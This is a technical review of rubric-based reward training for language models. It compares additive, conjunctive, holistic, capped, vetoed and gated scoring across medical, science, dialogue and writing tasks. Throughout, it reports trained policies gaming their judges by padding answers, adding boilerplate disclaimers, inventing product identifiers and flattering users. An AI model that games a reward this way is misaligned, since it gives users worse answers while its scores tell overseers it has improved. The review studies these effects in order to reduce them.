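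The fall in factual correctness also needs careful interpretation, because the scale counts errors. One or two wrong claims earn a 5, three or four earn a 3, and five or more earn a 1. A longer answer can therefore score lower even if the proportion of its claims that are wrong stays the same. In Mahmoud and colleagues' count of claims, when successive versions of the policy met more presence criteria on a question, their answers tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but the proportion of incorrect claims showed no relationship. The lower rating is reasonable, because a patient who reads the longer answer still sees more false statements, but it isn't evidence that the policy's individual claims became less reliable.

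On HealthBench the reversal is much weaker. Where both methods gave a clear majority, the trained model scored higher under the rubric on 68 per cent of questions, and judges without the rubric favored the untrained model on 57 per cent. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effect to HealthBench's rubrics, which put more weight on avoiding faults. That can't be the whole explanation, because the trained model never trained on those rubrics and the rubric-free judges never saw them. Length may explain more, since the trained model's answers were 1.7 times as long as the untrained model's on HealthBench, compared with 2.8 times on the main set of questions.

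Using a stronger judge during training reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it. According to GPT-5.4's ratings without a rubric, training with the weak judge lowered overall quality by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science. With the strong judge, the drops were 0.95 and 0.31. Even in the best case, science with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6 per cent of comparisons with the untrained one.

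No doctor or scientist compared the two models' answers, and the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* tended to choose longer answers, so human readers might have objected less than the panel did. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only once in each configuration, so another random seed might have given a different result. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is reassuring on that point. In its clinical runs, coverage rose by five points while appropriateness, measured on criteria held out from training, fell by 28, and the pattern held at two model sizes and with every seed. Its evaluators were also language models, and one from the training judge's own family found a smaller loss.

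### What the criteria asked for

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the cause is what the rubrics contain. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from the 500 questions by what the judge has to check. Presence criteria made up 90.2 per cent of the weight and absence criteria only 8.6 per cent, while 1.1 per cent fitted neither category. The split was more even in HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria, at 76.1 and 22.5 per cent. The table shows how often the untrained and trained models met each kind, with the two kinds of absence criteria at the bottom.

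| Criterion asks for | Share of weight | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| No unwanted content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| No factual errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

The largest increases were in disclaimers and topic mentions, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer. The theory of additive scoring predicts this, since an easy criterion adds as many points as a hard one of the same weight. But specific facts have so much weight that their smaller increase contributed nearly half of the 13.5-point rise in the total, while disclaimers contributed about a fifth. A typical specific-fact criterion requires the answer to explain that plasma volume increases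 more than red cell mass in pregnancy. A policy can't meet that criterion with boilerplate, so only part of what it learned can fairly be called superficial.

In the warning-sign experiment, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 on the medical rubrics when its instructions included the criteria and 0.25 when they didn't. No later version in the weak-judge run scored above 0.38 without the rubric. Some of this difference is trivial, because a criterion that names a fact gives the model that fact. Still, it seems that a model could have met many of the criteria it missed if it had known they would count. A policy that doesn't know which items will count can raise its expected score by including more of everything.

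The link between presence criteria and padding is only a correlation, because nobody trained a second policy on the same questions with a more balanced rubric to see whether the padding disappeared. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this kind of intervention as a next step.

The nearest thing to such an experiment is *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 32-billion-parameter model to recommend products, in one run with rewards that software could check and in another with criteria written for each request. The tailored criteria raised average helpfulness from 54.8 to 69.7, but also raised the rate of duplicate recommendations from 2.8 to 13.2 per cent and the rate of invented product identifiers from 11.3 to 29.5 per cent. The model was meeting criteria about content partly by repeating products and making up identifiers. Adding five general criteria aimed at these faults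 cut duplicates to 1.6 per cent and invented identifiers to 7.7 per cent, while helpfulness barely changed, at 68.8. In this case the faults shrank once the criteria covered them, which supports the idea that omissions from the rubric cause the damage.

### Conciseness falls even when it is on the list

But listing a quality in the rubric doesn't always protect it. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) examined the parts of the total score while training Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's chat questions. They had GPT-5.4 assign every criterion to one of five dimensions: instruction following, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. The total is a weighted average of the five dimension scores, so a dimension with many criteria, or heavily weighted ones, counts for more.

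As the total rose, the score for communication style stayed flat. Better answers tend to score higher on every dimension, which can hide a decline in one of them, so Xia and colleagues used a statistical method to isolate the variation unique to each dimension. After this adjustment, both communication style and factual reliability clearly declined. The researchers traced the decline in style to answers that met more criteria by listing irrelevant or redundant material. The criteria explicitly about conciseness made up a third of the weight within communication style, and the policy met them less and less often.

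These criteria were in the rubric throughout, so the loss is a case of compensation, in which the policy gave up the points for conciseness and earned more on other criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, that rubrics leave out what an answer should avoid, can't account for it. A developer who sees a line about brevity in a rubric can't be sure it will have any effect.

Quality outside the rubric rose and then partly fell back. On Arena-Hard v2.0, a benchmark that compares answers to difficult chat prompts, the policy's win rate went from 61.8 per cent before training to a peak of 70.8, and averaged 67.4 over steps 400 to 600. Average answer length grew by 38 per cent between those two steps. Even late in training the policy was better than the model it started from, so the harm was the loss of part of a real gain. The same reward also helped on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions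 with known answers, where padding earns nothing. After training on science questions, accuracy rose from 36.4 per cent to an average of 40.7 over the last third of training. (Xia and colleagues go on to rebalance the dimensions, a remedy that belongs with the other scoring changes discussed later.)

*Autorubric* reports the same trade-off without reinforcement learning. A small model reviewed scientific papers using a one-line instruction, its reviews were graded against ten criteria, and another model rewrote the instruction to fix whatever failed. A single rewrite raised the score from 0.47 to 0.85. The share of reviews that passed the conciseness criterion fell from 100 to 50 per cent, and between 40 and 60 per cent of the reviews contained invented details, although the rubric penalized misrepresentation. The test covered only ten papers, but it suggests that optimizing the sum causes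 the problem, whatever the method.

Judges may also be poor at noticing when an answer is too long. In a separate test of 100 invented chatbot replies, the judge model that *Autorubric* used recognized 14 of the 20 that were too brief but only 2 of the 14 that were too wordy, and it rated 11 of those 14 "just right". With a judge like this, a policy could pass a conciseness criterion without being concise, and the falling scores Xia and colleagues observed might understate the actual decline.

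### Longer answers and more hedging

The instruction-following experiments in *QUBRIC* show how the wording of the question affects length. When Zhang, Feng and colleagues trained on users' original, open-ended questions, answers grew by 56 per cent, from about 14,000 to 22,000 characters. Hedging language increased by 114 per cent, and the answers had less structure for their length. On validation questions, the trained model met fewer of the criteria that set limits on an answer but scored higher on criteria about reasoning. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same pattern in medicine, where compliance with criteria against unwanted content fell while almost everything else improved.

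These longer answers did not win more comparisons. On Arena-Hard's difficult prompts, the policy scored 68.6, against 71.0 before training on rubrics. The researchers also rewrote the questions as specific scenarios with a definite core answer, often with a length limit. Another policy trained on those questions scored 76.5.

The researchers say that answers to the rewritten questions stayed concise. They were about a quarter as long as answers to the original questions, but they also grew during training, from roughly 3,000 to 5,000 characters, a proportional increase at least as large as in the other run. Length alone is therefore a poor measure of box-ticking, since answers grew longer both in the run that produced a worse policy and in the run that produced a better one. A narrow question seems to limit the damage mainly by leaving less room for irrelevant additions.

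### Training runs that made answers shorter

Some models trained on sums of criteria give shorter answers. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) condensed physicians' criteria from HealthBench into 29 general ones and applied about a dozen to each conversation, all with equal weight. The trained model's answers averaged 364 tokens, compared with 683 for the original model, and scored higher on the physicians' own criteria.

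In one example, the task was to turn a few facts about a child's ear infection into a structured clinical note. The original model added examination findings that nobody had reported, such as a bulging eardrum. The trained model's note contained only the reported facts and scored 0.82 on the physicians' criteria, compared with −0.25 for the original model's note.

Several features of this experiment favored brevity. One of the 29 criteria requires the response not to be long, redundant or verbose, and another forbids invented clinical information. The policy also had the criteria in its instructions during training, so it could aim at the ones that applied instead of covering everything that might. The tasks came from the part of HealthBench about handling health data, where a good answer is often short. An explicit rule about verbosity may not be essential, though, because training on the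 physicians' original criteria for each conversation also shortened answers, to 425 tokens. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues warn that a model can still take shortcuts in a shorter answer, such as using stock phrases that the judge easily detects.

In the *Autorubric* training run, answers had become a third shorter by the best checkpoint, but they later grew longer again. Average length on the training questions fell from 1,158 tokens in the first pass through the data to 782 in the third, then rose to 1,452 in the fifth. Over the same passes, the score rose from 0.774 to 0.825, then fell to 0.698, and on the validation questions it ended well below where it had started. Box-ticking should make length and score rise together, so it doesn't explain the late growth. Answers can evidently get longer because training has become unstable, even when the extra text earns no points.

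## Experiments that score criteria jointly instead of one by one

In the training runs described so far, a lenient judge, an unbalanced list of criteria and the summing of scores could each have contributed to box-ticking. To isolate the effect of summing, researchers keep the prompts, the judge and the wording of the criteria fixed and change only the rule that turns verdicts into a score.

### The same criteria under different rules

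*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the most complete set of such runs. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on RubricHub's medical questions, using three random seeds for each rule. They measured coverage on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria and appropriateness on its consensus criteria, which they did not use in training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the answers on both sets. On the 34 consensus criteria, its agreement with physicians' verdicts was 0.62 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. The judge did worse on complex cases, with 0.45 against 0.57 for physicians.

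Scores in the table are out of 100, and length is the average number of characters in an answer.

| Scoring rule in training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Additive | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Additive, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Additive, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Conjunctive groups, same wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
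| Holistic, same wording | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric (rewritten groups) | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

In the conjunctive runs, the judge read the original criteria in two to five groups, with an instruction that everything in a group must hold, and gave one verdict per group. This recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost in additive training. Holistic scoring, with a single rating from 1 to 10 for the whole list, recovered 10.7. Results varied a good deal across the conjunctive seeds, but the worst (31.9) still beat the best additive seed (28.4). Coverage also rose, so joint scoring did not improve appropriateness by teaching the policy to cover less.

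The other two changes kept the sum and had little effect. In one, the researchers tripled the weight of the criteria tagged as critical, about one in seven, set formatting and duplicate criteria to zero, and gave a negative weight to criteria that called for needless tests. Appropriateness fell slightly, even though reweighting is the obvious fix for compensation. The other change, halving the length limit, shortened answers by 42 per cent and gained about one point. Holistic training produced answers nearly as long as additive training did, so its advantage in these runs did not come from brevity.

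The pattern also held in a model twice the size. The untrained model scored 62.5 for appropriateness, compared with 29.5 after additive training and 47.6 after holistic training. A judge from another company, GPT-5.6-luna, gave much lower scores overall but ranked the 4B models in nearly the same order.

### What a group does to the incentive

Under a sum, each criterion pays a fixed rate. Grouping makes the rate depend on the rest of the group. Let *w*ₖ be the combined weight of the criteria in group *k*, *W* the total weight, and *p*ⱼ the probability that the policy's answer meets criterion *j*. If the criteria hold independently of each other, the whole group holds with a probability equal to the product of its members' probabilities, and the expected score is

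$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_k \frac{w_k}{W}\prod_{j \in k} p_j$$

Raising the probability of one criterion *i* changes only the term for its own group. The rate it pays is therefore

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{w_k}{W}\prod_{j \in k,\; j \neq i} p_j$$

The policy earns almost no credit for meeting a criterion if it fails the rest of the group, but almost the group's full weight if it already meets the rest.

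In the earlier example, answer B, which met all nine minor criteria, outscored answer A, which met the critical one and three minor ones. The criteria could instead be scored in two groups, with points awarded only if every criterion in a group is met. The first group contains the critical criterion (5 points) and the three minor ones that A meets (1 point each), and the second contains the other six minor criteria. A completes the first group and scores 8/14. B misses the critical criterion, so it also loses the three minor points in that group and scores 6/14.

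The formula gives the incentives for a policy that meets the critical criterion 2 per cent of the time and each minor one 90 per cent of the time.

| Criterion | Rate under the sum | Rate with groups |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 0.357 | 0.417 |
| Minor, grouped with the critical one | 0.071 | 0.009 |
| Minor, in the other group | 0.071 | 0.253 |

The minor criteria that share a group with the critical one lose most of their value, as intended. But those in the other group are worth more than three times as much as before, because the policy is close to completing that group. Grouping therefore reduces the incentive to meet easy criteria only when they share a group with a hard one. It also does not make the hard behavior more common. With these probabilities, about 15 per cent of batches of eight answers would contain at least one that meets the critical criterion, and about 11 per cent would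 contain at least one that completes the critical group.

A poor choice of groups can be worse than no grouping. If the critical criterion shares a group with three minor criteria that A misses, A completes neither group and scores 0, while B still scores 6/14. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) replaces the flat list with a graph of dependencies between criteria, which is finer-grained than grouping. In the bicarbonate example, credit for the calculation could then depend on recommending the safe dose, but not vice versa. However, a person or model has to work out the dependencies for every question.

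The formula also assumes that the judge gives credit only when a response meets every criterion in the group. But the judge returns a single verdict for the group, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that the most common kind of wrong credit was accepting a compound criterion when only part of it was met. A lenient judge would therefore move the incentive back towards the one created by summing separate criteria.

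One check of the formula was inconclusive. The formula implies that a policy trained on groups should first complete the groups that were one criterion short. The researchers found this pattern in every seed, but the policy trained on the plain sum showed it too. Nearly complete groups may be easier to finish under any scoring rule.

### ProRubric

In the researchers' own method, ProRubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorts each question's twenty to thirty criteria into two to five dimensions before training begins, then rewrites each dimension as a short paragraph about what a good answer achieves. Each paragraph ends with a failure clause, a condition under which the answer earns no credit for that dimension, whatever else it contains. Each dimension carries the combined weight of its criteria.

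For the patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, 32 criteria became four dimensions.

| Dimension | Weight | Fails if, for example, the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency recognition | 59 | omits urgent medical evaluation |
| Possible causes | 118 | lists only harmless explanations |
| Expected tests | 36 | omits CT scans of both painful regions |
| Clear communication | 20 | ends without repeating the key safety message |

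A failure clause can penalize things that no criterion mentions. In the edit tests on fixed answers, adding a needless high-risk test barely changed the additive score but lowered the ProRubric score by 5.8 points. The clauses contributed less in training, where removing most of them lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5. This may understate their effect, because some failure wording remained.

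The clauses can also make a whole dimension fail over one missing detail. In the example, an answer fails emergency recognition if it doesn't tell the patient not to eat or drink, even if it tells them to go straight to hospital. Strong dimensions can also still offset weak ones. An answer that misses the emergency but completes the other three dimensions earns 174 of 233 points, or 0.75, while an answer that gets only the emergency right earns 0.25. The researchers acknowledge this, and say that ProRubric reduces the number of units that can offset one another but doesn't remove the problem.

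The ProRubric model answered the message "My baby has a fever" in about 5,300 characters and met both physician criteria, while the additively trained model met neither. Across seven benchmarks in medicine, science, writing and dialogue, ProRubric averaged 46.9 against 45.6 for additive training, and 52.2 against 50.4 with the larger model. ProRubric did slightly worse than additive training on ResearchQA (61.1 against 62.9), where a good answer surveys a broad range of studies.

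In medicine, however, rewriting the rubric added little to the gain from joint scoring. Holistic scoring of the original list of criteria matched ProRubric for the smaller model and scored slightly higher for the larger one. Graded by GPT-5.6-luna, the smaller model scored 22.4 with plain conjunctive groups, 21.6 with holistic scoring, 20.3 with ProRubric and 14.4 with the sum. A developer could apparently get most of the medical benefit by changing the judge's instructions without rewriting the rubric.

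### Other comparisons of sums and holistic scores

Gunjal and colleagues made the first direct comparison in 2025. They trained Qwen2.5-7B for 300 steps with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and scoring the criteria jointly gave the strongest results overall across HealthBench and a multiple-choice science test. They did not present this as a flaw in summing, and they left the choice of method to practitioners because the sum is easier to interpret. Their rubrics averaged only 7.5 criteria, and their main medical measure was the ordinary HealthBench score, which rewards coverage. The comparison therefore could not have detected a model that covered more but answered worse.

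Their instructions also asked the holistic judge to rate answers "based on how well it satisfies the rubrics" and to give higher ratings to answers that satisfy all of them. A judge following these instructions still rewards coverage, but can decide how much each additional item is worth.

That freedom seems to have mattered in training KMed-31B, a South Korean medical model described in November 2026. Its developers trained a version that had already learned from example consultations for 200 steps under each rule, using the same rubrics. The table gives scores on two physician-written tests, HealthBench Hard and HealthBench Professional, before and after an adjustment that deducts points in proportion to response length.

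| Test | Additive | Holistic |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard, raw | 56.19 | 50.50 |
| HealthBench Hard, adjusted for length | 3.82 | 31.94 |
| HealthBench Professional, raw | 68.30 | 64.07 |
| HealthBench Professional, adjusted for length | 44.57 | 53.45 |

By the end of training, the additively trained model met 89.6 per cent of the positive training criteria, compared with 72.9 per cent for the holistically trained model. Its answers also grew to about twice the length of the holistic model's. The size of the deductions implies that answers on HealthBench Hard averaged roughly 8,700 characters for the additive model and 4,400 for the holistic one.

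The size of this reversal depends on the length penalty, but the additive model would keep its lead only if extra text were penalized much less. On HealthBench Hard, the penalty would have to be below about 1.3 points per 1,000 characters, and it is actually 7.8. On HealthBench Professional, the break-even penalty is about 0.9 points and the actual penalty is 2.9.

The developers tentatively suggest that a holistic judge stops raising the rating once further items no longer change its overall assessment, while a sum keeps adding credit for every remaining item. They chose holistic scoring for this stage. In a short final stage, they returned to a weighted sum, using new criteria that a model wrote by comparing the policy's current answers with those of four other models. Each rule had only one run in this comparison, and the adjusted scores measure length, not whether a physician would prefer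 the answer.

Holistic scoring had different effects in the two medical experiments. In KMed-31B, it halved the length of answers and lowered raw scores. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, it shortened answers by less than a tenth, and coverage rose. The models differ in size and preparation, and KMed-31B reasons before answering, so it is unclear which result is typical.

Holistic scores can be gamed too. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on creative writing, using a judge that gave each story a single score based on a fixed rubric. The training score rose almost to its maximum, but the trained model's win rate against the original model did not consistently improve. They suggest that the policy was learning the judge's biases. They also argue that combining many criteria into one number makes it hard to identify, during training, which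 improvement raised the score.

Their alternative judges one criterion at a time. For each criterion, a frozen copy of the starting model compares every pair of stories in a group, and a story's score is the share of the others it beats. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion carries half the weight, and the earlier ones share the rest. On a fiction benchmark, the model trained this way won 73.9 per cent of comparisons with the starting model, compared with 57.5 per cent for the fixed rubric. Human readers preferred stories from the new method to the starting model's 70.5 per cent of the time.

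The method is a weighted sum of separately judged criteria, yet it improved results on HealthBench's consensus criteria by 25.4 per cent, where additive training in the other study had halved them. This is evidence against blaming addition alone, but Motwani and colleagues also changed the kind of verdict and kept changing the weights. A policy gets no extra credit for meeting a criterion that every other answer in the group meets equally well, so the easiest criteria soon stop adding to its reward.

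### How much of the damage comes from addition?

The runs with identical wording are good evidence that addition causes some of the loss in medicine, but they don't explain most of it. Every model trained with a joint rule scored at least 17 points below the untrained model on appropriateness. Part of that gap reflects the untrained model's short, cautious answers, which missed most of what the coverage criteria required, and a patient might reasonably want more. When judging answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the ProRubric model to the untrained one in about two-thirds of the pairs it could decide, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 80 per cent. Both preferred the untrained model to the additively trained one, in 66 and 94 per cent of decided pairs respectively.

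The researchers attribute ProRubric's remaining loss to the addition it still does across dimensions, but two of their own controls make that hard to accept. Holistic scoring and a version of ProRubric that merges all the dimensions into one involve no addition, yet they reached 36.7 and 36.9, the same level as ProRubric. The loss is more likely to come from what the criteria ask for or from a judge that too readily gives higher scores for more material.

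In another control, the researchers added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Its weight was between a fifth and a half of the combined weight of the other criteria. With the sum otherwise unchanged, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as with conjunctive groups, and coverage did not fall. With the same criterion added, holistic scoring reached 44.1 on appropriateness and ProRubric reached 43.1. The researchers do not count this as part of their method because the criterion covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria. That is a fair reason to leave it out of a comparison of methods, but the result still shows that a sum can recover much of the loss if the rubric includes the right criterion at a high enough weight.

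Results outside medicine are mixed. The researchers scored 200 answers in each of four fields on the same general criteria, such as whether an answer deals with the main request first and avoids repetition. The middle columns of the table show the change from the untrained model. The last column, which covers one seed, compares conjunctive groups in the original wording with the sum.

| Field | Untrained | Additive | ProRubric | Gain from regrouping alone |
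|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 | +11.0 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 | +2.6 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 | +7.6 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.5 |

The dialogue results support the claim about addition, since regrouping recovered the whole loss. In science, regrouping recovered less than a quarter of the loss, and holistic scoring gained between 0.5 and 3.2 points depending on the seed. Rewriting the criteria without grouping them gained about 2 points. Only ProRubric, which both rewrites and groups them, made a large difference. The researchers suggest that science criteria often call for a full derivation, and that a judge struggles to check several derivations at once unless someone has first combined them into a coherent description. They did not test this explanation separately.

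It is also debatable whether the science answers got worse. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared whole answers without a rubric, it preferred the additively trained model's answer in 262 of 300 pairs. It had marked that model down on the separate criteria, mainly for unhelpful or repeated material, which suggests that the extra completeness counted for more in the overall comparison. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's answer in 90 per cent of the pairs it decided.

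Writing is the clearest exception. Training on the plain sum raised appropriateness by 16 points, and both judges preferred the trained model almost every time. A model can therefore train on additive scores for hundreds of steps and give better answers by every measure the researchers used. They leave the reason open, but the number of criteria cannot fully explain it, because writing rubrics have about as many as medical ones.

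How hard training pushes on the score matters too. As a further control, the researchers trained a model to imitate answers that RubricHub supplies, each the best of six by rubric score, without any reinforcement learning. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, well above the untrained model, and the HealthBench score matched ProRubric's. The model lost ground elsewhere, including about five points on GPQA Diamond, the science test, but picking the best of a few answers by rubric score clearly did not do the damage that 300 steps of optimization did. (The comparison changes the source of the answers as well as the pressure.)

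Adding a KL penalty, which holds the policy near its starting point, produced a similar pattern. At a strength of 0.04, additive training kept 49.3 points of appropriateness, but coverage rose only to 28.4 because the policy had barely changed. The scoring rules differed more under a weaker penalty of 0.01. Additive training ended at 27.9 for appropriateness and 27.7 for coverage, while ProRubric ended at 48.0 and 30.5, with answers of about 4,900 characters. Of all the medical reinforcement-learning runs without the extra criterion, this ProRubric run came closest to gaining coverage while keeping most of the original appropriateness.

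Without the penalty, joint scoring mostly delays the decline in appropriateness. In repeat runs that saved the model every 50 steps, additive training lowered appropriateness from 55.8 to 35.9 by step 50, when ProRubric was still at 50.3. By step 300, additive training had fallen to 23.8 and ProRubric to 35.3. Nobody has published a longer run that shows whether the gap would last.

### The case for partial credit

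The strictest form of joint scoring would remove the reward for isolated points by giving credit only to answers that meet every criterion. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers with identical scores, because each score minus the group average is zero. Suppose a policy meets each of thirty criteria 90 per cent of the time, independently. About 4 per cent of its answers meet all thirty, and about 71 per cent of groups of eight contain no such answer. Most of the judging effort is therefore wasted, even though the policy is already good. A weaker policy would almost never produce a complete answer.

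In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) defend partial credit because an all-or-nothing score would treat an answer that meets 28 of 30 criteria the same as one that meets 15. A sum scores the first answer higher, so training can build on it. They had experts write 10 to 40 criteria for each of about a thousand demanding requests, such as drawing up a schedule under many constraints. On a companion benchmark, the best of 18 models met every criterion on only 40.4 per cent of tasks, and five models did so on fewer than 5 per cent.

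They trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 of the requests, scoring each response by the plain share of criteria it met. On held-out requests that share rose from 57.9 to 73.4 per cent, almost level with a model about sixty times larger without this training. The trained model also improved on two outside benchmarks that count only fully completed tasks, from 28.2 to 36.6 per cent on AdvancedIF and from 41.1 to 51.2 per cent on MultiChallenge. Partial credit had taught the model to complete more tasks, not to collect easy points in place of hard ones.

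The setting probably helped, because most of these tasks consist of requirements that the user wants met together, so covering more of them is close to the purpose of the answer. Nothing in these tasks really corresponds to a reminder about fluids that nobody asked for. The experts also tested each criterion by editing an answer so that the correct verdict changed, then checking that the judge's verdict changed too. They did not split criteria as finely as possible, because Mehta and colleagues warn that doing so can reward answers that are confidently wrong but superficially resemble right ones.

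They read answers from before and after training to look for hollow compliance and padding, and found no systematic decline. That check was informal, and the results come from one seed. They also didn't train a model with grouped or holistic scores, so the experiment shows that partial credit can work, but not that it works better than those alternatives.

Yes-or-no verdicts lose information even when a score adds up many of them. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared sums of yes-or-no verdicts with sums of the judge's degree of confidence in each one. With a small judge model, the confidence scores put 75.3 per cent of answer groups in exactly the right order, compared with 31.4 per cent for the yes-or-no verdicts, largely because the verdicts produced so many ties. The right order was defined by the number of criteria truly met, so the test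 measures the strength of the signal and not whether coverage is worth rewarding. Grouping criteria makes ties even more likely, because thirty equal criteria allow 31 different scores, while four groups with one yes-or-no verdict each allow at most 16.

In the version of ProRubric with a single dimension, all eight answers received the same score in 63 to 66 per cent of groups, and the policy learned nothing from those groups. Coverage reached 33.5, which was lower than the 35.0 for ordinary ProRubric but still higher than the result from summing. The loss is smaller than the argument for partial credit might suggest, perhaps because the judge did not strictly require an answer to meet every criterion and seems instead to have given an overall pass or fail. Under a strict rule, answers that met all twenty or thirty criteria would have been so rare that nearly all groups would have tied at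 zero.

Joint scoring can also give partial credit. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) observes that a weighted sum captures fine differences between answers but lets strength on extra criteria offset failure on essential ones. A judge can preserve some of those differences without assigning points to every item separately. When the ProRubric researchers let the judge grade each dimension from 0 to 3 instead of passing or failing it, appropriateness was 36.3 and coverage 35.1, both within a point of the original method. The holistic rating, which also allows partial credit by using ten levels for the whole answer, did equally well. In these medical runs, appropriateness fell furthest when each item earned its own points.

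## Caps, gates and balanced dimensions

Several methods keep a separate verdict for each criterion but limit how much credit an answer can get from the easy ones. The simplest is a cap. In the earlier example, answer A meets a critical criterion worth 5 points and three minor ones worth 1 point each, while answer B meets all nine minor criteria but misses the critical one. Under the plain sum, A scores 8/14 and B scores 9/14. If minor criteria can earn at most 3 points in total, the maximum falls to 8 points, so A scores 8/8 and B scores 3/8.

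The cap also removes the reward for useful breadth. An answer that meets all ten criteria scores 8/8 too, so its six extra items earn nothing, even if a reader would want them. If those items are padding, the answer still ties with A, because the cap doesn't penalize them.

A gentler rule makes each additional criterion add less than the one before. Suppose an answer earns points for minor criteria equal to the square root of the number it meets. Meeting all nine earns 3 points, the same maximum as under the cap, but the first adds 1 point and the ninth adds 0.17. Answer A scores 0.84, answer B scores 0.38, and the answer that meets all ten criteria scores 1.

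Neither rule makes the critical behavior more common. If all eight answers in a GRPO group miss the critical criterion and meet at least three minor ones, they tie at 3/8 under the hard cap, and the policy learns nothing from them. That may still be better than the plain sum, which would reinforce whichever of them met the largest number of minor criteria.

*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) lists alternatives to the weighted sum, including saturation-aware aggregation. Under this method, improvement on one dimension of a rubric adds little to the score beyond some threshold, which should encourage balanced improvement. The paper describes the method only in general terms. Its trained model, built on Qwen3-30B-A3B, gained an average of 5.2 points across seven independent benchmarks of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction following,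 but that result is for the whole training system and doesn't show what saturation contributed.

### Vetoes

The same system uses vetoes, under which failing one critical dimension cancels the credit from all the others. Huang and colleagues examined suspiciously high-scoring answers from early runs and identified recurring tricks. In later runs, an answer scored zero if it opened with a compliment on the user's question or contained praise of its own quality. They report that this filter prevented sudden jumps in reward and allowed longer training, but again they give no separate benchmark result for it.

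*CARE* (2026), a method that revises rubrics during training, gives the formula for a veto:

$$R_{\text{veto}} = R \prod_{v} s_v$$

Here *R* is the ordinary rubric score, and *s* is 1 if the answer passes veto criterion *v* and 0 if it fails. A single failure makes the product zero. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which covers questions about images, a confirmed pitfall also cancels the separate credit for a correct final answer.

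If missing the critical criterion triggers a veto, answer A keeps its 8/14, answer B drops to 0, and the answer that meets all ten criteria scores 14/14. A veto therefore prevents other criteria from making up for the missing critical one while still rewarding breadth, and the cap cannot do both. But once an answer passes the veto, the remaining criteria add up as before, so padding still earns points. A mistaken veto also reduces a good answer's score to 0, so the rule suits faults that a judge can recognize reliably, such as a compliment in the first sentence.

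### Prerequisite gates

A veto acts on the whole score. The method in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, called GEAR, discounts only the criteria that presuppose something the answer lacks. Before training, a language model draws up a graph of these dependencies for each question. The judge scores every criterion separately, and GEAR then adjusts the scores, starting with the criteria that presuppose nothing:

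$$q_i = p_i \prod_{j} \left(q_j + (1 - q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\right)$$

The judge's score for criterion *i* is *p*, between 0 and 1, and *q* is the score after adjustment. The product runs over the criteria that *i* presupposes. Each contributes a factor of 1 if the answer fully meets it and λ if the answer misses it, where λ is the share of its credit that criterion *i* keeps. By default λ is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite and 0.2 for a strong one. It is 0 when criterion *i* applies only under some condition. For example, a penalty for omitting a medical disclaimer makes sense only if the answer gives medical advice.

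In the bicarbonate example, the full-dose answer earned 5 points for applying the formula and 3 for using the patient's values, but it recommended a dangerous dose. If both criteria strongly presuppose recommending about 150 mEq, the answer earns only 1 and 0.6 points for them, and its total falls from 9 to 2.6. Its score drops from 0.41 to 0.12, while the short answer's score stays at 0.41.

The researchers trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, with three seeds for each rule, and averaged their scores on benchmarks of medical dialogue, writing and legal reasoning.

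| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gating (no credit if a prerequisite fails) | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Hard gating on the same graph did worse than no gating. One wrong verdict on a prerequisite cancels all the credit that depends on it, including credit the answer deserves. In 300 human-labeled cases, hard gating preserved 23 per cent of deserved credit, while GEAR preserved 65 per cent. Conjunctive groups also withhold credit completely, yet they beat additive scoring in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. Each group received a single verdict, so an error on one criterion did not automatically cancel the rest.

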